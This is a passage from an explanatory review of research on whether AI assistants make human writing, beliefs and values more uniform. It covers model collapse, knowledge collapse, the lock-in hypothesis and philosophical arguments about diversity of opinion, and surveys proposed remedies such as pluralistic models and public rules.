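Other things besides ChatGPT changed after 2022. Research fields grew, websites gained and lost contributors, and many words that models use unusually often had already been getting more common before then. Studies that include a comparison account for this better than a plain before-and-after count. Yakura and colleagues compared the words they studied with blends of other words, and Burtch compared experienced contestants' work with their own earlier work. Such comparisons rule out some other explanations but cannot establish cause as firmly as a randomized experiment can.

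Collections of text also mix writing by people, by machines and by people using machines. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least connected websites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most connected ones. A collection that gains many small websites could therefore become more uniform even if no existing writer changes style.

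Suppose that human texts have a variance of 1 on some measure of style, and AI-generated texts have the same average but half the variance. The table shows how different events change the variance of the whole collection.

| What happens | Overall variance |
|---|---|
| People write everything, as before | 1.00 |
| AI writes 24% of texts, and people's own writing stays the same | 0.88 |
| People write everything but move 6% of the way to a common style | 0.88 |
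| AI writes 24% of texts, with an average one standard deviation away from people's | 1.06 |

The second and third rows look the same in the data, although human writing has changed in only one of them. In the last row, a quarter of the texts have become more alike, but the variance rises because the collection now contains two separate groups. AI may therefore have had an effect even if the variance stays level or rises.

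Detectors can help to separate the groups, but they mark text as AI-generated when it has patterns typical of a model, and some people write that way unaided. Visokay and colleagues estimated the rate of false alarms partly from pages published before 2022, when there was very little AI-generated text, and corrected their figures. Sourati and colleagues used one of the same detectors without such a correction. That detector relies on how predictable a text is, and their complexity score includes the predictability of vocabulary. They argue that this is not circular because they related the share of AI-written texts to the variance of complexity, not its level. This answers part of the objection, but a change in human style could still affect both the detected share and the variance.

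### No survey of converging opinions

Nothing in these records reveals what people believe. A podcast host who says "meticulous" may hold the same political views as before.

No published survey seems to test whether opinions have grown more alike since ChatGPT, although surveys could answer the question directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), conversations with AI models changed the beliefs of 4,088 Americans in much the same way as deliberative polls do. In these polls, citizens discuss an issue in depth and answer the same questions before and after. The conversations' effects hardly differed between models. If that also holds in ordinary use, people's beliefs may shift in similar ways even if they use different assistants.

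A suitable survey would need people who answered questions about their opinions before November 2022 and have answered them again since. Researchers would have to compare heavy users of assistants with non-users who started out with similar views, and check whether disagreement fell by more among the heavy users, because elections, wars and social media also change how much people disagree across the whole population. This comparison remains possible because about half of US adults still did not use chatbots in early 2026. But many non-users read AI-generated text and talk to people who use assistants, so the comparison would probably understate the effect on the population.

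## Simulations of feedback between people and models

Simulations can follow feedback between people and models over many rounds. People write texts, a model learns from them, and people take ideas or wording from the model's answers into their own writing, which the next model learns from. Text records from the ChatGPT era cover only a few years, so they cannot show where this process leads in the long run.

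Feedback between people and models makes texts more alike only if some step changes the mixture of ideas. Suppose that 60% of essays favour compulsory voting, and that a model trained on them favours it 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Half of the next writers take the model's answer, and the other half reflect the mixture in the essays they have read. The share in favour rises to 65%. If a new model learns from these essays and the process repeats, the share reaches 91% after five rounds. Without retraining, it would never exceed 69%. With retraining, the share levels off at 75% if the half who write alone always split 60 to 40, whatever they have read.

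This feedback can happen without training a new model, because many assistants search the web before they answer. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports simulations by Graphite, a firm that advises companies on their visibility in AI search. Models that relied on AI-generated pages increasingly made the same recommendations. Pages written by people can have the same effect. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and builds an article around its list. An AI detector would not flag the article, because a person wrote it, but other assistants may find the list and repeat it.

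### Models that learn from models

The simplest simulations include models but no people. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models degrade when each one learns from text the previous one produced, which they called model collapse. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) reproduces one of their examples, in which the model had to continue a passage about church architecture. By the ninth generation, it was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

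Part of this loss is due to chance. A word that makes up one in 30,000 words of a text has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 30,000 words. If the next model learns only from that sample, the word is permanently lost. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured this loss in simple models that predict each word from the two before it, starting with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

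| What each new model learned from | Rare words left after 12 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text, 90% output | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text, 70% output | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text, 50% output | 86% |
| All earlier text, including the original | 100% |

Le could predict the first four results to within three percentage points from word frequencies alone. Random loss was therefore enough to explain them, without any pull toward particular words.

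Selecting likely outputs makes the loss of rare words much worse. In another experiment, Le used a small pretrained language model and kept only the half of its texts to which it assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words were left, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Developers make a similar but milder selection when they prevent a model from using its least likely words. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) identifies this practice as one cause of collapse.

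In the best-known early experiments on model collapse, generated text replaced most or all of the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models don't collapse when generated text accumulates alongside the original human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that these models can still be worse than models trained only on human text.

Several models can also resist collapse better than one. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, then retrained the copies on their combined output. A single model did best in the first few rounds, but four models did best over all ten. The benefit of using several models was greater with larger models, and it persisted when 10% of the text was human. Hodel and West suggest that models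 with different training data correct each other's errors. However, the study measured how well the models predicted human text, not how varied their output was. Commercial models also learn from much of the same text and often give similar answers, so four companies' models may differ less than the four copies in the study.

### Knowledge collapse

Unlike models, people can look for missing ideas. Peterson simulated 25 people who could pay for a sample of knowledge, take a cheaper sample from an AI, or do nothing. Knowledge in the simulation follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. The AI offers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which would leave out 45% of ideas on an exact bell curve. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more for samples that bring it closer to the full curve, so they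 have a reason to look for rare ideas when public knowledge contains too few of them.

Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, it was 0.09 if AI samples cost as much as the others, 0.22 if they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they were 50% cheaper. (Peterson describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is more than four times as large.)

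Selection of likely ideas causes the narrowing, and generational change compounds it. Every ten rounds, a new generation mistakes current public knowledge for the full range of ideas, and the range the AI covers shrinks with it. Without generational change, the tails of the distribution still get thinner, but the loss does not keep growing. The effect is minimal if the AI covers ideas up to two standard deviations from the average. People can prevent much of the loss if they notice quickly that rare ideas have become valuable.

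Peterson chose these values for illustration. There is some evidence that models underrepresent rare items, but not that they cut them off at any particular point. When Peterson repeatedly asked two small models to list twenty languages, they mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although sign languages have slightly more users worldwide than Italian.

Knowledge can also collapse when the AI's answers are good. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people who study a problem learn about their own situation and also add to general knowledge that others can use. An AI that gives accurate personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile. If people reduce their effort enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely. *Cognitive Commons in the Age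 of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how strongly effort responds to AI advice, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also questions their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge itself.

Le derived a related result about accuracy. Suppose finding something out uses up 30% of the value of a correct answer. People then prefer to ask the AI model as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. As more of them ask, fewer write down anything they have found out themselves, and the AI model's accuracy falls to 70%. On average, people end up no better off than they were without it, unless they can check its answers easily. Le has not tested this on real users. Le's theoretical model and the one by Acemoglu and colleagues are both about how much people know, and neither implies that people's opinions become more alike.

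### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that the feedback loop could leave a whole population with a false belief that new evidence hardly affects. In their formal model, one AI and many users try to estimate the same number. In each round, every user makes a new, imprecise measurement and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are in it. The AI combines these reports and sends back the result, which each user combines with their own measurements.

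More confident estimates get more weight, but low trust reduces that weight. The AI multiplies each user's stated confidence by λ₁, and users multiply the AI's confidence by λ₂. A value of 0 means no trust, and 1 means as much trust as in one's own estimate.

The problem is double counting. The AI's estimate already includes what each user reported earlier, but users treat it as independent evidence. They become more confident and report this higher confidence to the AI. If there are *N* − 1 users, each trip to the AI and back multiplies the borrowed confidence by

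(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

With 100 users and both trust values at 0.09, the product of the three numbers is 0.81. A measurement comes back with 81% of its original weight, then 66%, and so on, which adds up to about five times the weight it should have. Every measurement is overcounted in this way, so new ones can still correct old ones, and everyone approaches the true value. If both trust values are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 20 trips a measurement has 45 times its original weight. New measurements can then no longer correct old ones, and the users become increasingly certain of a value that depends on chance errors in the earliest rounds.

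Qiu and colleagues show that lock-in occurs when the product is greater than 1. As printed, their theorem is about users' private estimates, which would approach the truth in any case, but the proof is about the combined estimates.

Averaging produces the agreement in this model. Neither the AI nor the users favour a particular value, and different runs settle on different ones, so there is no cultural attractor. The users would eventually agree even with little trust, because they all measure the same thing. With high trust, they instead agree on a wrong value and become certain of it.

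With 100 users, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. But this assumes that the AI's trust in each user stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI divided its trust equally among them, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. Users who realized that the AI was partly repeating their own reports would also discount its answers, which would lower λ₂.

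Having several models can also prevent lock-in if each learns only from its own users. If trust is 0.15 in each direction, the product of the number of users and the two trust values is 2.25 for 100 users of one model. If those users are divided equally among four models, the product is 0.56 for each group of 25.

Qiu and colleagues studied beliefs expressed in words by giving 100 AI agents opinions from a Reddit debating forum. One of the four topics was whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" and then revised their opinions. The authority ran on the same model as the agents, GPT-4.1 Nano, and had access to beliefs from the group. On every topic, the agents' opinions ended up near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On Ginsburg, they were divided at first,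 averaging near 0.5, but clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

Averaging alone cannot explain this, because it would have brought them to the middle. The instructions probably contributed. Qiu and colleagues told the agents to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. They also set the agents' trust directly, with phrases such as "moderately high trust".

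The model's defaults may also have mattered. One agent believed that Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy. The authority had instructions to choose an existing belief, but it wrote its own version, that her decision "reflected her resilience and dedication". The agent then concluded that her resilience justified staying. This looks like directed transformation, which the formal model leaves out. Repeating the simulation with an authority that cannot see the group's beliefs would help show how much of the movement comes from feedback.

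### Signs of lock-in in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations, arranged these in a tree, and focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The smaller the branch needed to contain two concepts, the more closely related they are. From this, the researchers calculated a diversity score between 0 (all concepts identical) and 1 (all unrelated).

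The diversity of value-related concepts fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may find more uses for a model as they become more familiar with it, which would increase diversity.

They found more consistent results around the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Each time, the trend in their main measure turned downward, and the decline was sustained. Most of the alternative measures agreed, though one trended upward after one of the switches. They then followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the drops only reflected a change in who was using the site. Among these users, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

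This is weak evidence for the feedback loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and it is impossible to tell from the conversations whether it had learned from recent users. The score also reflects the subjects people raise rather than their views on them. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention the same concept, so diversity could fall while disagreement stays the same. Qiu and colleagues call their findings preliminary and recommend randomized experiments.

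### Less variety, slower progress

A loss of variety could also slow how quickly skills improve. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) adapted Henrich's model of skills such as arrow-making, in which everyone imitates the best person and a lucky few surpass them. They assumed that AI reduces both how far imitators typically fall short (α) and how much their results vary (β). People who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while people who use it as a substitute leave most of the work to it.

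In Henrich's model, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The table applies this formula to 1,000 people, with values from one of Zhong and colleagues' simulations.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner compared with the person imitated | Rise in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | -0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | 0.8 | 0.475 | -0.53 | 2.76 |
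| Substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | -0.36 | 1.37 |

In the simulation, an individual did best by using AI as a substitute. But if everyone did so, skill improved only half as fast, because the next generation had fewer exceptional results to imitate. When people copied the AI habits of more skilled people, substitution became the dominant use. Complementary use could become dominant only if people had most of their contacts, typically over 90%, within their own group. This gave a group of complementary users time to become more skilled than other groups before substitution spread to it.

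In the group simulations, however, Zhong and colleagues assumed that even complementary use reduces the spread by a larger percentage than it reduces the shortfall. By their formula, complementary use then slows progress compared with using no AI, though it is still the less harmful of the two kinds of use.

The narrowing is an assumption of this model, not a result. The AI raises the average result but reduces the spread, which leaves selection less variation to act on. With the table's values, AI that reduces the shortfall by 20% speeds up progress if it reduces the spread by less than about 5%, and slows it down otherwise. Different AI systems could restore some variation by producing different kinds of results, but the model includes only one system.

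Standardization could even help people discover new things. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that people can combine ideas from different fields more easily when AI puts those ideas into similar forms. Variety would then fall at first and recover later, provided people treat AI output as raw material. Ghafouri offers this as a prediction and has not measured it.

### Measured and assumed values

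The simulations differ in how much they owe to data.

| Simulation | Based on data | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Model collapse | Word frequencies, losses in small trained models | How much human text future models will learn from |
| Peterson's knowledge collapse | None of the main values | The AI's range and price, how quickly people notice missing ideas |
| Formal lock-in model | None | Trust in both directions |
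| Lock-in among AI agents | Starting opinions | Level of trust, ban on neutral answers |
| Group selection | Direction of AI's effects | Size of those effects, contact between groups |

Some of the missing values can be estimated. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about a quarter of web pages, so training data resembling the web would contain far more human text than the 10% that was enough to halt the decline in Le's experiments. But some of the human text, like the article about the best films, contains ideas that came from an assistant, so the share of independent human thought is probably smaller.

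Trust is harder to estimate because experiments on persuasion measure how far opinions move, whereas lock-in depends on whether people discount an answer that partly repeats what they and other users told the model. An experimenter could ask people to estimate a quantity, show them an AI's summary of everyone's estimates, and tell only half of them where it came from. If both halves became equally confident, people would not be doing the discounting that prevents lock-in.

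## Preserving diversity of belief under each account

Whether convergence is worth preventing depends on what people converge on and what disappears in the process. In the lock-in simulations, a whole population could become certain of something false, which would be a loss. But if assistants persuaded everyone that germs cause disease, few people would want the old disagreement back.

### The case for disagreement

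John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for preserving diversity of belief in *On Liberty* (1859). Its first premise is that any opinion, however popular, may be false or only partly true. People discover such errors by comparing the opinion with its rivals, so they need the rivals even if most are wrong. Mill added that people who never hear a true opinion disputed tend to forget the reasons for it. He also thought people should hear the opposing case from someone who believes it, not just from their own teachers.

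This argument matters only if rivals would otherwise disappear. Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a group of sensible people can neglect a promising approach because each prefers a better one. Suppose ten researchers are looking for a cure, and only one of two approaches can work. On the evidence, the first has a 60% chance of being the right one and the second 40%, and each researcher who follows the right approach has a 20% chance of finding the cure. If all ten follow the first, someone finds the cure 54% of the time. If six follow the first and four the second, someone finds it 68% of the time.

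An assistant that recommended the first approach to all ten would give each of them good advice but lower the group's chance of success. To avoid this, the ten only have to work on different approaches, which they can do while agreeing about the evidence. Kitcher thought that competition for credit would lead some scientists to the neglected approach anyway.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) is closer to the worry about beliefs. In Zollman's model, scientists test whichever of two treatments they currently think is better and share their results with their contacts. A few unlucky early results can make everyone abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups in which each scientist hears from only a few others make this mistake less often, but they take longer to agree. Zollman's historical example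 is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers gave it up after a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

Stubbornness also helped in Zollman's model, because scientists with strong initial opinions kept testing the unpopular treatment. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, the group did worse, because disagreement lasted too long. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that limited contact helps when the problem is hard, for instance because the treatments are nearly equally effective or there is little data, but otherwise only slows the group down.

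Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose work Sourati and colleagues rely on, studied variety in how people solve problems. In their simulation, problem solvers searched a ring of 2,000 random numbers for the highest, and each could check only the numbers at three fixed distances ahead. A group of ten randomly chosen solvers did slightly better than a group of the ten best individual solvers, because the best ones used similar distances and got stuck in the same places.

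The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the accompanying theorem assumes most of its conclusion. The theorem requires that whenever the group is stuck on an answer that isn't the best, somebody in the population can improve it. A large enough random group will almost certainly include that person, while the group of top performers may consist of near-copies of one individual. The simulation's result also depends on its numbers being random. When Patrick Grim and colleagues made neighbouring numbers similar, so that skill on one problem carried over to the next, the most able solvers often won. The simulation therefore shows that variety can beat ability, but gives little reason to expect this of a real committee.

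A simpler argument, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, is that a majority can be more accurate than its members if their errors are independent. Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right. Their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes much more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 90%. This matters for elections, juries and peer review, where people pool their judgments, but much less when each person acts alone, as when deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

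### The case for agreement

Mill thought that people would dispute fewer questions as knowledge grew, and that the number and importance of settled truths roughly measured human well-being. In Kitcher's and Zollman's models too, diversity is useful because it helps people find the right answer. Once they have found it, continued disagreement does harm. Parents who doubt a safe vaccine leave their children unprotected, and a greater variety of beliefs doesn't make up for that. The AI agents that Brockers and colleagues tested tended to move toward the scientific consensus on questions that had one, so a pull toward the model's default can make people's beliefs more accurate.

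Shared expectations also help people cooperate. Drivers need to agree on a side of the road, though either will do. Traders who all expect debts to be repaid can manage with fewer contracts and lawyers. Even people who want to live in very different ways benefit from agreeing to settle their disputes by voting or in court.

Convergence on a factual question is a loss mainly when the question is still open, when the shared answer is wrong, or when people need to combine independent judgments. An assistant cannot always tell which questions are still open. In 1960, for example, a well-informed assistant would have said that bacteria do not cause ulcers, which was later shown to be wrong.

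### Why values are different

Hong and Page's problem solvers are all looking for the highest number on the ring, and Kitcher's researchers are all looking for a cure. Both arguments are about variety in how people pursue a shared goal, so they don't apply when people disagree about the goal.

Disagreement about values needs a different defence, because no experiment can settle how much weight to give tradition or ambition in the way one can settle a dispute about ulcers. Well-informed people who reason carefully still answer differently, and some of that difference may be appropriate because their lives differ. For example, a strong duty to support relatives makes more sense where there is no state pension. Mill defended what he called "experiments of living" partly for this reason, and partly because people who only follow custom never exercise their own judgment. If there are undiscovered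 moral truths, early agreement would also carry the risk that Zollman described, and no laboratory result could reopen the question.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that a loss of this kind would be hard to notice. Unlike people who lose their jobs, people whose values have changed may see nothing wrong, because they judge the change by their new values. The absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing has been lost. However, people also judge every successful moral reform by their new values. Most people today approve of the abolition of slavery by standards that many of their ancestors did not share, and that does not make abolition a mistake.

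How a change in values came about seems a better test than whether people approve of the result. Someone who came to rank achievement above loyalty after weighing reasons for it could learn how this happened without wanting to change back. But if they did so because careers happened to come up more often than families in a chatbot's answers, they might well reconsider on learning this. By this test, a small shift in values that nobody noticed can matter more than a large one that people argued over.

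### If selective copying is the cause

Selection needs variants to choose from, so one remedy is to give people more sources. Some evidence suggests that this works. In the experiment in which AI examples made people's ideas more diverse, participants saw the AI examples alongside examples from other people.

Adding sources does little to preserve diversity if everyone chooses the most popular option. Suppose 60% of essays on compulsory voting use one argument and 40% use another. If new writers pick arguments in proportion to their popularity, the shares stay the same on average. If they pick in proportion to the square of popularity, the leading argument's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. Setting a language model's temperature to 0.5 changes its output probabilities by the same arithmetic.

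Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the effect of popularity in 2006 by offering 48 unknown songs to more than 14,000 people. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the successful songs became much more successful than when people chose without the counts. The researchers divided the people who saw the counts into eight groups, and different songs became the most popular in different groups. Hiding or delaying such counts should therefore preserve variety within each group. An assistant that searches the web could similarly stop treating the number of pages that recommend a film as a measure of its quality.

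A visible record of where a claim came from would help people count sources correctly. If ten articles repeat one ChatGPT list of the best films, a reader who knows this will treat them as one opinion. Users could also avoid lock-in by discounting an assistant's answer when they can see that it partly repeats what they told it. But source labels can also strengthen prestige bias, as when readers accept a claim because it came from a famous university or the newest model.

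### If reconstruction is the cause

If models and minds reconstruct what they receive, adding sources helps preserve diversity only if the sources have different defaults. For example, suppose a large group's opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each use of an assistant moves a user 30% of the way to the assistant's position. The table compares one assistant at 0.2, five assistants all at 0.2, and five assistants at -0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Each user's first assistant is chosen at random, regardless of the user's opinion.

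| Assistants | Spread after 1 use | Spread after 10 uses |
|---|---|---|
| One, at 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Five, all at 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Five at different positions, each user stays with one | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Five at different positions, each user picks one at random every time | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Having five companies does not protect diversity of belief if their assistants all pull users toward the same attractor. If each assistant has a different attractor, the spread of beliefs is almost the same as with a shared one after a single use, so a short experiment would miss the benefit, but after ten uses more than half of the original spread remains.

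A different kind of variety survives, though. Users who stay with one assistant end up in five tight clusters, and their starting points have almost no effect. Those who switch between assistants hear a wider range of views but become more alike as a group, because the different pulls average out. A policy that encourages people to consult several assistants could therefore broaden each person's outlook while making the population less diverse. These results assume that the assistants' pull never weakens and that nothing else influences users.

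Commercial models often give similar answers, so the second row may describe the current market better than the third. If so, changing the defaults is more promising. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarizes proposals by Yalda Daryani, Sourati and Dehghani, who find that models tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. They want developers to train models on text from more languages and regions, involve anthropologists and cultural communities in later tuning, and have reviewers judge answers by several standards.

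The last proposal responds to a gap. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that the Anthropic researchers who published an influential early account of tuning on human ratings let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

But moving the attractor does not necessarily weaken it. If every company adopted the same, more representative mixture of texts and standards, the shared default might suit more people but still draw everyone toward it. Preserving variety requires either weakening that pull or making the default depend on what each user brings to the conversation.

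Users have some control over both. The delegation hypothesis holds that people's choices stay varied except where they leave them to the assistant. If this is right, a writer who decides on the argument and leaves only the spelling to the assistant loses little variety, provided the model does not change the argument.

Forming a view before asking should also help. In the example above, someone who already has a view keeps 70% of their distance from the assistant's position after one use, while someone without a view may simply adopt that position. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think first, for example by having them give their own answer before they could see the AI's. People choosing healthier ingredients for meals followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they got the advice and an explanation at once. However,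 participants liked the most effective designs least, which gives companies little reason to adopt them. The experiment measured errors, so it is only indirect evidence about diversity.

### If broadcast is the cause

If people paste in answers unchanged, varying the answers to the same question does the most to preserve diversity. If an assistant has five equally good outlines for an essay and gives each user one at random, two users share an outline 20% of the time instead of every time. Having five assistants instead of one would not help if they all gave the same outline.

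Developers may not need to retrain a model to make its answers more varied. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers to a request, along with the probability of each. This increased the diversity of creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The researchers attribute the lack of variety to human raters' preference for text that feels familiar.

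Random variation in an assistant's answers suits essay outlines and short stories, but not the dose of a medicine. On a contested moral question it raises a fairness problem, because two people with the same dilemma would get different advice by chance. Giving both people the full range of answers avoids this, but only if they read past the first one.

### Showing users the default

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a writing tool that lets users see a model's default and move away from it. The tool has the model write 12 answers to the user's prompt, turns them into embeddings and calculates their average. It then plots the answers on a map, with a yellow zone where they lie closest together. Users can add their own draft to see how near it is to that zone, and a slider sets how strongly the next answer should avoid the default.

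To produce that answer, the tool uses two models from the same family, one larger than the other. Before each word, both models give every candidate a score, and the tool calculates

adjusted score = larger model's score − λ × smaller model's score

where λ is the slider's setting. Words that both models favour lose much of their advantage. The tool also penalizes phrases that recur in the 12 default answers and excludes words that the larger model finds very unlikely. Without that exclusion and some limits on repetition, the subtraction produced gibberish.

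With λ at 1.2, answers to creative prompts were 85% further from the average default answer than ordinary answers were, and answers to technical prompts were 167% further. Khan and Wester describe this as an increase in diversity, but answers could all move the same distance from the default in the same direction and be as alike as before. Diversity depends on how far the tool's answers are from each other, and for creative prompts that distance rose by less than a quarter, from 0.40 to 0.49.

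In a further test, this distance peaked at a λ of 1.2. At 2.4 it had fallen almost to its ordinary level, although the answers were still far from the default. With only five answers per prompt at each setting, the drop may be noise, but it would also occur if the strongest setting replaced one attractor with another. The answers also became less relevant to the prompt as λ increased. Embeddings cannot separate new wording from new ideas, so part of the gain may be only stylistic.

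Khan and Wester then asked 16 people to rate finished answers. The raters judged those with λ at 1.2 more coherent and more useful than ordinary ones. They also judged them more original, though this difference could be due to chance. Nobody wrote anything with the tool, so the study does not show whether having the slider makes people's texts more varied, let alone their beliefs.

The map may even backfire. Before the researchers explained the yellow zone, only four of the 16 participants understood that it marked the most common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. Users who make this mistake would steer toward the default, as people do when they see download counts. Khan and Wester recommend labels that distinguish "common" from "good". That seems sensible, but the music experiment suggests that people may favour the common option even when they understand the label.

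### Models that represent several viewpoints

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to represent several viewpoints. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model takes whatever perspective the user requests. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would, so if 40% of that population opposes compulsory voting, the model opposes it in 40% of its answers.

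Each of these addresses a different cause of homogenization. Offering a range of answers gives people who copy selectively something to choose from. Steering lets users replace a default that would otherwise reshape their work, but only if they think to ask. Matching the proportions of views in a population directly counteracts broadcast. Sorensen and colleagues also found early evidence that tuning on human feedback makes this matching harder. The tuned models they examined matched the distribution of human survey answers less closely than the untuned versions did.

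*Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, proposes combining a large model with smaller ones, each trained on texts from a particular community. When a user asks a contested question, the smaller models write comments and the large model combines them into one answer. In tests, these answers represented a wider range of values. But the large model writes the final text, so it may rephrase a religious objection in the same measured tone as everything else, as assistants did with students' essays.

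These tests examined what models write, not what readers later believe. Models also only partly meet Mill's demand. A model can state the case against a view more completely than most opponents could, but it does not believe that case and can argue the other side just as fluently. Whether people take a position less seriously when it is presented without belief is an open question. Answers that list several viewpoints can also narrow debate. If every user sees the same four positions on compulsory voting, a fifth will have trouble gaining support.

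### Personalization

An assistant that adapts to each user has no single attractor. If it presents each user with their own original view, it doesn't reduce the spread of opinion. But it may present a slightly more extreme version of that view. Suppose the position it presents is 1.2 times as far from neutral as the user's original view, and the user moves 30% of the remaining distance toward it with each use. The spread of opinion eventually grows by 20%, and opponents and supporters both become more extreme.

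The evidence suggests this risk is real. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao compared people who used an AI chatbot to research controversial topics with people who used ordinary web search. The chatbot users asked more one-sided questions, especially when the chatbot supported their existing opinions. This kind of personalization preserves disagreement in the population but deprives each person of the opposing arguments that make disagreement useful.

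A cruder form of personalization infers a user's views from their nationality, age or religion. This preserves differences between groups but can erase differences within them. If an assistant suggested the same typical Indian festival to every Indian user, their essays would grow more alike, even though they might become easier to tell apart from American essays.

Developers are moving toward greater use of personal information. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest guidance for its models includes a new part on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what a person wants. Under the new text, models should adapt to a user's history without generalizing too far from it (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). This restriction could keep a model from inferring a user's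 political identity from one remark. However, such guidance concerns what helps an individual user, so it can't ensure that the population keeps its range of views.

### Public rules

Sahoo proposes to make diversity a legal requirement. Governments would track an index of human influence over culture. The index would combine the share of popular works made by people, the share of distribution decisions people control, the share of social interaction that is between people, and the diversity of AI output. Assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for cultural minorities, would meet every 18 months to set binding standards. New kinds of AI cultural product would need approval before release, and an international body would coordinate the rules.

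Sahoo treats beliefs and practices as variants that compete and spread, which is the language of selective copying. This fits the proposals on who controls distribution. The diversity requirement applies to what models produce, and so would also affect broadcast. It compares two measurements:

diversity index = entropy of AI output / entropy of human output

with a maximum of 1. Entropy is a measure of how evenly something is spread over categories. If human works draw equally on four value traditions, their entropy is 2 bits. If AI output draws on one tradition 70% of the time and on each of the others 10% of the time, its entropy is 1.36 bits and the index is 0.68.

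If people imitate the AI until their own works have the same 70-10-10-10 mixture, the index rises to 1, a perfect score, even though the AI has not changed and the culture has become less diverse. Sahoo acknowledges that the human baseline can shrink and suggests that the assemblies reset the requirement when it does. A baseline from before 2022 would be safer, but it would also penalize changes in human culture that are unrelated to AI.

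Sahoo also proves that any minimum above zero prevents complete uniformity, but with a minimum of 0.1 and the same four traditions, an AI could still use one of them 97% of the time. The index doesn't measure reconstruction either. A model might write in all four traditions when asked and still revise every draft into the same kind of essay. To detect this, regulators could give assistants a varied set of drafts and measure how much of the variation survives revision, as Perez and colleagues did in the telephone game.

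Nobody has tried the proposal, and it has risks that Mill would have recognized. A public body that decides which AI companions suit a community's values could easily favour the community's majority. Sahoo concedes that organized interests could capture the assemblies, that official lists of a community's values could keep those values from changing, and that citizens might knowingly vote for more AI in their culture. Mandatory approval would also be slow, and large companies could afford it more easily than small ones whose models might have had different defaults.

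### What developers say they want

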